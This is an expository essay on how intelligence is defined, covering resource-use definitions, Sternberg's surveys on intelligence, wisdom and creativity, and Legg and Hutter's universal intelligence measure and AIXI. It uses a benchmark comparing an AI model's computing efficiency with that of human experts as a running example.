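# Intelligence as the wise and creative use of resources, and what such definitions say about AI systems

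## What a definition of intelligence has to do

Intelligence has no agreed definition. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists some 70, from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. They repeatedly refer to an agent (a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal), its success at that goal, and its ability to adapt when goals or surroundings change. Some also set a condition on how the agent reaches its goal. For example, the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that intelligence is the ability "to use optimally limited resources – including time – to achieve goals". A resource-use definition treats intelligence as, at least in part, how well an agent uses limited resources to reach its goals. One everyday version also requires the agent to use its resources wisely and creatively.

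Whether an AI system counts as intelligent can depend on the definition. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the American company Anthropic, and 19 other models on problems from AI research. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI system, the same for every participant, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had at most 40 hours of computing on a single high-end chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits. On average, the best human attempt at each problem used 2.3 times as much computing as Opus 5.5 needed to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). By Kurzweil's definition, Opus 5.5 is more intelligent than the experts, at least at this kind of work.

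Joseph Chen of the University of Tokyo would disagree. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the prediction. Chen concludes that the AI agents in commercial use in January 2026, when he was writing, were not intelligent, because they did not make predictions unprompted or had no benefit of their own to pursue. His point about benefit would still apply to Opus 5.5, whatever it scored.

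Opus 5.5 is a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Developers usually train such models further to follow instructions and reason. Training sets the weights, the numbers in the network that determine its output, and these normally stay fixed once the model is in use. Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer. An AI agent is usually a language model that can use tools, for instance to run programs or search the web, and works through a task in many steps. Chen objects that most AI agents learn only during training. This is true of their weights, but an agent can still keep notes and change course within a task, as the models in *TasteVal* did after each experiment.

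### Resources, wise use and creative use

The definition that asks for wise and creative use has three components, and the *TasteVal* results bear on each of them differently.

Resources are whatever an agent uses: time, computation, memory, energy, data, actions, money, prior knowledge. Someone has to decide which of these to count. Jaffe and Sherburn counted the chip time used by experiments. They did not count the model's own thinking, so a model could write as much text as it liked between experiments, within an overall limit of 120 hours. In money, the gap between model and expert looks much wider than 2.3 to 1. An Opus 5.5 attempt cost $282 on average and a human attempt $9,123, with salary at $119 an hour making up most of the difference. Neither figure includes the cost of training the model or educating the expert. None of these ways of counting is the correct one, and a definition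 that only mentions "resources" leaves the choice open.

Wise use can mean judging well how far to trust a result and when to stop using resources. The human experts did better at this. In their strongest attempts, the researcher first measured how much scores varied by chance between runs, and later discarded any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea partway through. Wisdom can also mean choosing goals that justify the resources, which *TasteVal* cannot test because the problem was already chosen for every participant.

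Most psychologists call a product creative only if it is both original and effective. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model sort 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty. Some followed a known recipe, some combined published components, and some changed a component structurally. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and a search of about 1,600 further experiments from the most efficient attempts found none either. The experts' submissions also lacked new components, as 20% followed known recipes, 72% combined published components, and 8% changed a component structurally. If a definition of intelligence required inventing new components, neither the experts nor the models would meet it, at least on problems with a 40-hour budget.

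The closest documented precedent for the three-part definition comes from the psychologist Stoddard, whom Legg and Hutter quote. He listed seven marks of intelligent activity, including "economy", "social value" and "the emergence of originals". Economy corresponds to the careful use of resources, and originals to creativity. Social value covers only some of what people mean by wisdom.

### Having resources and using them well

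Omohundro (2011), in *What is intelligence?*, defines intelligence as "the ability to solve problems using limited resources". He includes the limit because many tasks become easy with unlimited computation. A program can then solve them without insight by trying every possible answer.

A second reason comes from an objection to the definition that Legg and Hutter prefer, on which intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The LessWrong post *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources* argues that a gift of a billion dollars would greatly raise a person's ability to achieve goals almost anywhere, yet nobody would say it had raised the person's intelligence. A reader replied that the money belongs to the environment, not the agent. In Legg and Hutter's mathematics, an agent brings only its way of reasoning to each new environment. The post's author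 accepted this for the formal version but pointed to charisma and physical strength, which help with many goals and which people do regard as belonging to the agent. The post proposes that intelligence helps an agent both choose good plans and carry them out, whereas wealth helps mainly with carrying them out.

That works fairly well for people. The distinction is harder to make for AI systems, because money buys inference compute, which can improve the choice of plans. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by having an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran. It used chip time an estimated 1.38 times as efficiently, though the uncertainty range included no gain. The total cost rose by 53%. One can describe the result as a more intelligent system or as the same system with a larger budget.

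The usual remedy for the billion-dollar objection is to divide by what the agent spends. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in 2008, and Muehlhauser (2011), in *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”*, used it to answer a version of the objection in which Bill Gates hands over ten billion dollars. The numerator, optimization power, has a definition of its own. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, starts from all the outcomes that were possible and ranks them by the agent's preferences. One then counts the outcomes at least as good as the one the agent brought about:

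optimization power = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

intelligence = optimization power ÷ resources used

Yudkowsky's measure divides an agent's optimization power, in bits, by the resources it uses. An agent that hits a target so small that a random choice would hit it one time in a million has exerted about 20 bits of optimization power. An agent given money can achieve more by spending it well, but the spending also counts as resources used, so the ratio improves only if the agent gets more out of each dollar than before. Yudkowsky calls evolution stupid by human standards for the same reason. It produced the butterfly, which no engineer can build, but it took billions of years and a planet full of organisms.

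The economist Robin Hanson objected that just dividing by resources makes little sense, and Yudkowsky (2008), in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, largely conceded the point. He compares a mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations to one that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratios are equal, yet the second mind is probably much better designed. Blind guessing, at one guess per operation, would find a one-in-a-trillion target, which is 40 bits, in about a trillion operations. Doubling the number of guesses adds only one bit. The first mind might therefore be doing no better than blind guessing, while the second does about 39 bits better.

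Hanson wanted a production function instead, the economist's description of how output varies with each input. Yudkowsky answered that this presupposes prices. He argued that computing time is interchangeable but memories and ideas are not, and that a market's valuation of them is only as good as the traders who make it. One reader suggested that something is a resource only if spending it on one goal makes it unavailable for another. Prior knowledge is hardly a resource by that test, since using a fact does not use it up. Another reader objected to the numerator. A few lines of code can produce ten million identical binary digits, yet this scores almost ten million bits because only two of the possible sequences qualify. Producing a pleasant song of the same length is much harder but scores fewer bits. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because a human sees the short program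 at once. He conceded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources.

### Carnap's explication and Chen's comparison

Muehlhauser advises people who find that they mean different things by "intelligence" to replace the word with what they mean by it, such as "problem-solving ability," and see whether any disagreement about facts remains. This prevents confusion, but researchers still have to decide which meaning is worth measuring.

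For that purpose the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described explication, the replacement of a vague everyday concept with an exact one that serves inquiry better. Asking whether an explication is true makes no good sense, he argued, and one can ask only whether it is more satisfactory than its rivals. His example was the word "fish", which once covered whales and seals as well. Zoologists narrowed it because the narrower concept let them say more. Carnap had four criteria:

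- Similarity to ordinary use. The new concept should fit most cases in which people used the old one, though considerable differences are allowed.
- Exactness. The rules for applying it should be precise enough to connect it with other scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness. It should help to formulate general laws.
- Simplicity, which matters only where candidates do about equally well on the rest.

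Carnap also distinguished three kinds of concept. Yes-or-no concepts sort things into classes, such as metal and non-metal. Comparative concepts, such as "warmer", rank them, and numerical concepts, such as temperature, measure them. Numerical concepts are generally the most fruitful. He knew of exceptions in psychology, where researchers had defined a quantity by an exact test, found no laws that connected it with anything else, and dropped it. In these terms, the factor of 2.3 for Opus 5.5 is numerical, Yudkowsky's fallback is comparative, and Chen's negative verdict on AI agents is yes-or-no.

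Chen took the four criteria from Pei Wang, an AI researcher who had already applied them to intelligence. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang finds the field's working definitions "not equivalent and even incompatible". Chen applies the criteria to six definitions and asks which would allow a fair comparison of humans with machines.

| Intelligence as | In its favour, according to Chen | Against it |
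|---|---|---|
| IQ test score | Long and productive use in psychology, education and law | The scale comes from human scores, and developers can train a system for the test |
| Solving complex problems | Close to how AI researchers already measure progress | "Complex" has no fixed meaning across people, let alone machines |
| Maximising reward | Simple, and productive in AI research | People value the same reward differently, and nobody can measure their inner rewards |
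| Adapting to environments | Wide support among experts | Bacteria and tardigrades adapt very well |
| Learning efficiently | Testable, and independent of who owns the most data | Children would outrank adults |
| Predicting accurately | Simple and easy to check | A weather forecasting system would qualify |

His own definition fixes the last of these by adding benefit as a criterion. Under it, a person who foresees rain and takes an umbrella is more intelligent than one who foresees it and gets wet.

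Some of these assessments are open to challenge. Chen faults the learning-efficiency definition for assuming unlimited data and computation, but François Chollet, its best-known advocate, counts prior knowledge and experience as resources used. Chen's own definition is also less exact than he suggests. Under it, whether an animal benefits from licking a wound depends on whether the observer thinks licking helps. Chen admits this and replies that the ordinary notion of intelligence is partly subjective too. That reply supports the definition's similarity to ordinary use, but not its exactness. Chen also set out to find a definition for comparing humans with AI, but he concludes that the intelligence of today's systems cannot yet be measured.

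Chen's verdict on AI agents rests partly on fact and partly on definition. He describes unprompted prediction as simulating actions and their consequences in advance, then revising the forecast as results come in. When Jaffe and Sherburn kept Opus 5.0 thinking between experiments, it commonly wrote down numerical predictions of the results and conditions for stopping an experiment early. That looks much like the ability Chen found missing, even if the experimenters' set-up encouraged it. Such observations can't settle the question of benefit, which depends on the definition. An agent that works entirely for its user might predict perfectly and still not qualify as intelligent, unless the user's gain counts as something the agent values. Chen allows this extension for people who act for their families.

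The resource-use definition is not among Chen's six, but it can be judged by the same criteria. It is fairly similar to ordinary use, since it gives the expected answer about the billion dollars. Its weak point is exactness. Chen considers defining intelligence as making the best use of one's memory, and objects that "memory" means different things in a person and a computer. The same objection applies to energy, time and prior knowledge, and "wisely" and "creatively" are vaguer still. *What is Intelligence?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, adopts optimization power divided by resources as a working definition but says that it is imprecise. It notes that engineers made progress on self-driving cars without settling what counts as one. The definition is simple enough without its adverbs, but "wisely" and "creatively" each bring in a concept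 that needs its own explication.

The strongest argument for defining intelligence by the use of resources is that the definition is fruitful. Jaffe and Sherburn scored the same set of attempts in two ways. When they measured only final results, the leading models' performance relative to the experts doubled about every 14.6 months from 2023 to 2026, with no significant change of pace. When they measured the computing needed to reach a given score, performance doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. A forecaster who looked only at final results would have missed the acceleration.

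## How people use the words intelligent, wise and creative

Similarity to ordinary use is one of Carnap's criteria, so whether wisdom and creativity are part of intelligence depends partly on how people use the three words. The direct way to find out is to ask them. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing rejected this method for the question of whether machines can think. He argued that if common use settled what the words mean, the answer would have to come from a Gallup poll. He thought that was absurd and replaced the question with another.

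In *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*, the psychologist Robert Sternberg (1985) surveyed people about all three words without defining any of them. He was looking for implicit theories, the ideas people already have about a word, rather than explicit theories, which psychologists build and test on people's performance.

### Ratings of ideal people

Sternberg first wrote to professors of art, business, philosophy and physics at American universities and asked them to describe behaviours typical of an ideally intelligent, ideally creative and ideally wise person in their field. Between 20 and 26 in each field replied. Seventeen adults from New Haven, Connecticut, who had answered a newspaper advertisement, did the same for people in general. Sternberg kept every behaviour mentioned at least twice, which left between 107 and 156 for each group.

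In the first experiment, larger samples from the same populations rated every behaviour on their group's list once for each ideal, from 1 (extremely uncharacteristic) to 9 (extremely characteristic). Sternberg averaged the ratings and correlated them across behaviours. A correlation near 1 between intelligence and wisdom means that people expect much the same behaviour of an ideally intelligent person as of an ideally wise one. If the correlation is negative, behaviours rated as more characteristic of one ideal tend to be rated as less characteristic of the other.

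| Group | Respondents | Behaviours | Intelligence and wisdom | Intelligence and creativity | Creativity and wisdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art professors | 65 | 119 | .78 | .55 | .48 |
| Business professors | 70 | 131 | .51 | .29 | −.24 |
| Philosophy professors | 65 | 107 | .42 | .56 | .37 |
| Physics professors | 85 | 138 | .68 | .64 | .14 |
| Laypeople | 30 | 156 | .75 | .33 | .27 |

Creativity and wisdom were the least related pair in every group, and for the business professors the relation was negative. Intelligence and wisdom were the most closely related pair for every group except the philosophers, for whom intelligence and creativity were closest.

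Sternberg's explanation is that people see the wise person as conserving experience and the creative person as defying it. The lists support this. Laypeople expected a wise person to act within his or her own limitations, and a creative person not to know them and to try what others think impossible. The business professors included knowing when not to act in wisdom, and associated creativity with escaping conventional thinking and exploring new products. Sternberg also cites an older study in which the psychologist MacKinnon had architects describe themselves with a list of adjectives. "Inventive", "independent" and "individualistic" were typical of the more creative architects, and "responsible", "moderate" and "practical" of the less creative.

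The order of the correlations is more reliable than their size. The lists contained only behaviours that people had named as typical of at least one ideal. Adding behaviours typical of none, such as losing one's keys, would probably have raised all three correlations. Because each group rated a different list, the table also can't show that artists see creativity and wisdom as more closely related than physicists do.

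### Sorting, self-ratings and letters

For the second experiment, Sternberg took the 40 behaviours that laypeople had rated highest for each word. Forty Yale students sorted each set into piles of behaviours likely to occur together in one person. Sternberg then used multidimensional scaling, a statistical technique, to reduce the piles to a few main dimensions. The strongest dimension for intelligence ran from practical problem-solving to verbal ability. For wisdom it ran from reasoning to what Sternberg calls sagacity, which includes listening to others, considering advice and being fair. More than half of the nine problem-solving behaviours under intelligence also appeared under reasoning for wisdom. The strongest dimension for creativity ran from unconventionality to making connections between ideas. The unconventional end, which included making up rules as one goes along, being impulsive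 and taking chances, shared no behaviours with problem-solving or reasoning. The end for connecting ideas shared three with reasoning for wisdom, including recognising similarities and differences.

Behaviours that make good use of limited means appear in Sternberg's lists for all three words, though he did not ask about resources. Thinking quickly comes under intelligence, although none of the main dimensions for intelligence is about using resources economically. Making something unique out of the materials at hand comes under creativity. Wisdom has a cluster that Sternberg labels "expeditious use of information", which includes seeking out details and learning from past mistakes. The physics professors counted finding shortcuts as creative, and knowing whether a problem is likely to yield important results as wise.

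The third experiment compared people's ideas with psychological tests. Thirty New Haven adults rated themselves on the behaviours, and Sternberg scored how closely each person's pattern resembled the laypeople's ideals. Resemblance to the intelligent ideal correlated .48 with a nonverbal intelligence test and .43 with one of two tests of social intelligence. Resemblance to the wise ideal correlated .38 and .46 with the two social tests, but −.01 with the intelligence test. So although people describe the two ideals in similar terms, those who saw themselves as wise did no better on the intelligence test than anyone else. These figures are rough, because only 30 people took part. Sternberg included no creativity test because he thought the existing ones measured only trivial aspects of creativity.

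Finally, 40 adults read 54 short letters of recommendation for invented people and rated the intelligence, creativity and wisdom of each. "Gerald", for example, had good problem-solving ability and could grasp complex situations, while "Doris" thought quickly and questioned the norms of society. Sternberg could predict these judgements well from the first experiment's ratings of the same behaviours, with correlations of .89 for intelligence and creativity and .96 for wisdom. Readers hardly distinguished intelligence from wisdom, as their ratings of the two correlated at .94. The correlation was .69 for intelligence and creativity and .62 for creativity and wisdom. The last correlation was again the weakest, though much stronger than in the first experiment, perhaps because some letters were simply more flattering than others.

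The samples limit how far these findings apply. Only 17% of the professors answered the first questionnaire, and between 32.5% and 42.5% answered the second. Those who answered may have had unusual views. Every sample was from the United States, and Sternberg warns that ideas about the three words differ between cultures, change as people age and may shift from one period to another. The ratings he collected are more than 40 years old.

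The limited evidence on usage gives fair support to including wisdom in intelligence and weaker support to including creativity. A definition that requires both wisdom and creativity fits usage worst, because, of the three qualities, people see these two as least related to each other.

### Guilford's view and Sternberg's synthesis

Psychologists' theories differ on which of these concepts includes the others. J. P. Guilford, who published an influential model of mental abilities in 1967, treated creativity as an aspect of intelligence. *Problems in the Assessment of Creativity* describes his model as a theory of intelligence that includes some cognitive aspects of creativity, and adds that a full theory of creativity would also have to cover the non-cognitive ones. If creativity is partly temperament, such as a willingness to take risks, only part of it can be included in an ability like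 intelligence.

Sternberg's correlations between intelligence and creativity, from .29 to .64, are compatible with Guilford's view that creativity is one aspect of intelligence among several, so Sternberg went too far in considering his ratings clearly inconsistent with it. Guilford's theory was also explicit, and Sternberg wrote in the same article that an explicit theory should be tested by whether it accounts for performance. The people who gave the ratings could be wrong about what intelligence includes.

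About twenty years later Sternberg proposed a combination of his own, called WICS, for "wisdom, intelligence and creativity, synthesized". *The WICS Model of Organizational Leadership* presents it as an account of what the best leaders have. Its central concept is successful intelligence, the ability to attain one's goals in life within one's social and cultural setting. Several mental processes underlie it: recognising that a problem exists, defining it, allocating resources to it, representing it mentally, forming a strategy, monitoring progress and evaluating the result. Creativity produces solutions that are novel and good. Wisdom directs intelligence, creativity and knowledge towards a common good.

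WICS is partly a resource-use definition, since allocating resources is one of the underlying processes. Sternberg also uses resources to separate intelligence from creativity. Intelligent people solve problems well but may spend their resources on unimportant ones, whereas creative people look for problems worth solving.

In the synthesis, according to Sternberg, a person can be intelligent without being creative or wise, but needs some intelligence to be creative, and both intelligence and creativity to be wise. The everyday definition reverses this order by requiring wisdom and creativity for intelligence. ASCD's *Assessing What Matters*, an article on using these ideas in schools, gives the example of a used-car salesman who convinces customers to buy bad cars. He may have a lot of practical intelligence, but he isn't wise. The everyday definition therefore implies that he isn't intelligent,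 and few of his customers would agree with that.

Sternberg later made wisdom part of intelligence. *Speculations on the Role of Successful Intelligence in Solving Contemporary World Problems* (Sternberg, 2018) calls wisdom "an integral part of successful intelligence", to the extent that intelligence covers success for society as well as for the individual. Sternberg argues from history rather than from the way people talk. He points out that average IQ rose by about 30 points over the twentieth century while problems such as climate change and organised violence remained, and that intelligence in the conventional sense served Stalin as well as Mandela. This is a good argument for schools to teach more than conventional intelligence, but a weaker one for changing the word's meaning, because anyone who says that intelligence can serve bad ends is already using the word for something separate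 from wisdom.

### What researchers say about language models

In a more recent survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked researchers what they mean by intelligence and whether language models have it. They recruited through social media, seven academic mailing lists and research groups in their own networks, and received 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025, mostly from academics in Europe and North America. The largest groups worked on language processing, machine learning, neuroscience and computational linguistics. Another 86 people started the survey but did not finish it. Many of them stopped after giving their personal details, which Højer and colleagues take as a sign that even interested researchers find it hard to specify what they mean by intelligence.

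Respondents chose from 13 possible criteria for intelligence. The most popular were generalization, meaning success with new types of data and situations (86%), adaptability to new environments or tasks (83%), and reasoning (83%). Creativity, which respondents could define as they liked, got 56%, about the same as achieving goals. A small majority therefore considers creativity relevant to intelligence, which gives Guilford some support. The options included neither wisdom nor any measure of resources used, such as efficiency, so the survey doesn't show what researchers think of them. Thirty-five respondents described criteria of their own, and social and emotional traits came up repeatedly.

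29% of respondents agreed that current systems based on language models, such as ChatGPT, were intelligent, and about 40% expected future systems built on similar technology to be intelligent. When respondents picked intelligent entities from a list, they chose these systems less often than ants and more often than amoebas. About 56% of students called the systems intelligent, compared with about 23% of senior researchers.

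Answers also varied with people's goals in their work. The 16.2% who aimed to create intelligent technology were more likely than others to call language models intelligent, while those who studied or criticised technology's effects on society were more likely to disagree strongly that the models are intelligent. Both associations were modest, and the survey can't show whether people's goals influence their views on this question or their views influence which goals they choose.

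However, respondents' research goals made no significant difference to which criteria they chose. People who chose much the same criteria still disagreed about whether the machines were intelligent, so something other than the choice of criteria must explain the disagreement. They may have had different beliefs about what the models could do, or different standards for meeting the criteria. They may also have meant different things by "reasoning", as Højer and colleagues acknowledge. Several respondents objected to the yes-or-no format because they saw intelligence as a matter of degree.

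Beliefs about the models clearly affected the answers. For each of the three leading criteria, between 54% and 59% of respondents said the systems did not meet it. They were judging the models of late 2024, long before Opus 5.5 used computing more efficiently than human experts in *TasteVal*. A researcher with the same concept of intelligence could give a different answer today.

No later survey seems to have repeated the question. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports a study for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling existing systems was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. This is a forecast about a method, and a person could share it and still consider today's systems intelligent.

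### What usage can settle

How people use a word can show when a definition of it is likely to mislead. Participants who read letters in Sternberg's study hardly separated intelligence from wisdom, so people who hear that a system is intelligent may also expect good judgement from it. Anyone who calls Opus 5.5 intelligent only because it uses computing power efficiently should say so.

A definition can depart from ordinary usage without being wrong, as Carnap's example of "fish" illustrates, but ordinary speakers do not always follow the experts. In *Theory of Intelligence*, a review of Sternberg's work, Taber points out that some people still call air and water elements, although chemists classify air as a mixture and water as a compound.

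Unlike chemists, intelligence researchers have no agreed technical concept to replace the ordinary one. When Rindermann, Coyle and Becker (2013) asked specialists in *Expert Survey* whether "intelligence" differs from "cognitive ability", the answers split almost evenly. Until some definition of intelligence proves as fruitful as the chemists' definition of "element", ordinary use should carry more weight in defining intelligence than it does in defining chemical terms.

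## Intelligence as reaching goals in many environments

Psychologists had no exact concept of intelligence that AI researchers could adopt, but many of their definitions shared features. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) turned those features into a formula that applies to people, animals and machines.

Legg and Hutter began with ten definitions of human intelligence. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905, wrote of "the faculty of adapting oneself to circumstances". Dearborn, another psychologist, called it the capacity to learn or to profit by experience, and the list also includes Sternberg's successful intelligence. All ten describe an individual who interacts with an environment. Words such as "profit" and "success" imply a goal, though the definitions don't specify which one. The emphasis on learning and adapting implies that the individual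 does not fully know the environment in advance. Legg and Hutter combined these features in their working definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

They picked these ten definitions because they already shared this outlook. They separately discussed definitions based on abstract thinking, knowledge or efficiency, and either absorbed them into their own definition or rejected them. The agreement among the ten is therefore weaker evidence of consensus than it looks.

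### The formula

In the formula, an agent and an environment take turns: the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. The reward replaces instructions, because a machine, like a dog, may not understand language. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar when it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess.

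The agent's score adds up its results in every possible environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any such history.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
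- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a reference machine, a simple theoretical computer that can run any program (a universal Turing machine).
- Υ (upsilon) is the result, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

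An environment's weight halves with each extra bit in its shortest program. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter chose this one to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests already reward this preference. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

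Averaging over environments also separates intelligence from luck. Suppose a stranger points at one $10 note after another and gives you each one if you say yes. An intelligent person will have learned to say yes by the thirteenth note. If the stranger secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth, the intelligent person will be shot, while someone too dim to see the pattern might survive. The dim person does better in this environment but worse on average across environments.

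For example, an environment with a complexity of 3 bits has a weight of 1/8, and one with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. Agent A does well in the first environment and earns nothing in the second, while agent B is mediocre in the first and perfect in the second.

| | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score | Score if the complexities are exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
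| Agent A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.113 | 0.001 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.063 | 0.125 |

B has the higher unweighted average, 0.75 against 0.45, but A wins because environment 1 counts 128 times as much as the other. Swapping the two complexities makes B win easily, though neither agent has changed.

### AIXI and the cost of computation

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter defined before he and Legg derived their measure from it. Hutter (2009) gives its rule for choosing an action in a single line in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*. AIXI considers every program that, given its actions so far, would have produced exactly the observations and rewards it has received. Each program is a hypothesis about the environment and has the weight 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length. AIXI then works through every possible course of actions and responses to the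 end of its lifetime, averages the total reward over the weighted programs, and takes the action with the highest average. After the next observation, it discards the programs that predicted something else and repeats the calculation.

No computer can run AIXI. Finding the shortest program for an environment would require testing all the shorter ones, but some of these never stop, and no general method can tell which. A proof that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a short version. Suppose a computer program could eventually learn to predict every computable sequence of 0s and 1s. We could then build a sequence by running the program at each step and writing down a digit to which it had given a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable, but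 the program never learns to predict it.

AIXI also has unlimited computing time. Hutter acknowledges that his theory neglects computation, so playing chess perfectly becomes trivial, as do puzzles whose solutions are easy to check but may take an enormous search to find. He argues that driving a car does not become trivial, because the problem is hard to state exactly. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that a bounded version, AIXItl, limits the length and running time of the programs it considers.

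The measure has no term for computation, memory or energy. Legg and Hutter left these out on purpose, and call the addition of resource limits to a definition "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if limits are an unavoidable part of reality, a definition need not mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, they argue, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller, though Yudkowsky's ratio of optimization power to resources would rank the rat higher.

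The rat is a good example of how people use the word. The claim that limits are superfluous is less convincing, because in the formula the environment waits while the agent computes. A program that answers in a second and one that answers in a century get the same score if they give the same answers. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table, and argued that it would have no intelligence. Legg and Hutter answer that they don't care how an agent gets its results, so by their definition brute force that performs as well as insight is equally intelligent.

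However, the formula does account for how much experience an agent needs. An agent that needs a thousand attempts to learn what another learns in ten may lose reward in the meantime, so fast learners score higher. The measure is therefore a resource-use definition for data and actions, but not for computation. Other formal definitions also penalize the use of computation.

### The choice of reference machine

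An environment's complexity depends on the reference machine, just as a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Changing machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of an interpreter that lets the new machine run the old one's programs. Legg and Hutter regard this limit as some protection, but admit that changing machines can still change the ranking of agents. In the example above, the exchange alters each complexity by seven bits, which the limit allows because practical interpreters are much longer than that.

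Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the ranking of agents can depend on the choice of reference machine. For any agent that a computer can run, someone can design a reference machine that gives it a score close to the maximum. This is true even of an agent that always does nothing. In that case, the machine gives most of the weight to one environment, which runs as normal while the agent does nothing but gives zero reward forever after any other action.

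AIXI is vulnerable in the same way because it weighs its hypotheses with a reference machine. If that machine is badly chosen, AIXI keeps following almost any policy, however poor, as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from it. It expects something terrible to happen if it deviates, so it never does, and never learns that the expectation is wrong. Such an AIXI can score close to the minimum when its intelligence is measured with an ordinary reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is only "a relative theory of intelligence".

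The choice of machine matters much less for pure prediction than for an agent, which learns only about what it tries. A predictor sees the right answer each time and corrects itself, so a different machine adds only a limited number of errors.

Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural choices, but they know of no satisfactory account of what makes a machine natural. One proposal is to require short translations to and from a standard machine, but someone still has to choose the standard machine. A rigged machine may also be close to an ordinary one. To make AIXI stick to its policy whenever it expects a reward above one-thousandth, the rigged machine needs at most ten extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs.

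Leike and Hutter prove that for any two agents that behave differently, some environment rewards the first and punishes the second, and another does the reverse. Neither agent therefore does at least as well as the other everywhere. These proofs show what can happen with some machine, and reversing the ranking of a person and a thermostat may require a very contrived one. Legg and Hutter expected, but did not prove, that the choice among simple machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Where two agents have different strengths, as A and B do, even a modest change of machine may affect which one ranks higher.

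Legg and Hutter have since co-written a report on AI beyond the human level with Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026). *From AGI to ASI* concedes that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice. It also discusses the complaint that performance across all computable worlds is irrelevant to the one world people live in. Restricting the set of worlds would require strong assumptions, but one could instead choose a reference machine that reflects which environments matter.

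*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) makes such a choice openly, by using a language model as the reference machine for a test of sequence prediction. One sequence is Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro. A program for it on a bare theoretical computer would have to spell out a good deal of geography, but a language model needs only the description "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". To get a problem's difficulty in bits, the paper adds a term for how improbable the shortest such description is under the model to the logarithm of the number of steps the model needs to carry it out. Twelve language models took the test. They succeeded less often on harder problems (a correlation of −0.79), and their scores agreed fairly well with a general index of AI capability from the research group Epoch AI (0.76). So a reference machine shaped by human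 culture can give a sensible ranking, at least for prediction. The agreement is not evidence that the ranking is independent of human interests, because the index also reflects them.

### The objection to Occam's razor

Even with an agreed reference machine, one can ask why simple environments should count for more. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They object that "simplicity" is vague and that people interpret it very differently. They also know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be the true ones. They point out that simple and complex things coexist in nature, where particles combine into galaxies and molecules into mammals.

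K is exact once the machine is fixed, so the formula is not vague. The best reply to the question of foundations comes from the theory of prediction. A predictor that weights hypotheses by simplicity makes a number of errors that is at most roughly proportional to the complexity of the sequence. This result assumes that some program generates the sequence, but not that the program is short. In a complex world, the predictor makes more mistakes before it learns. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), which Hutter co-wrote, argues on such grounds that the method essentially solves the old philosophical problem of how to generalise from experience.

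This reply has two gaps when applied to a measure of intelligence. It covers only prediction, and Leike and Hutter's results show that acting agents have no similar guarantee. It is also less reassuring for an agent with little time to learn. *Grounding Occam's Razor in a Formal Theory of Simplicity* (2020) accepts that simplicity serves agents with large resources and long lives, but adds that people are not in that position.

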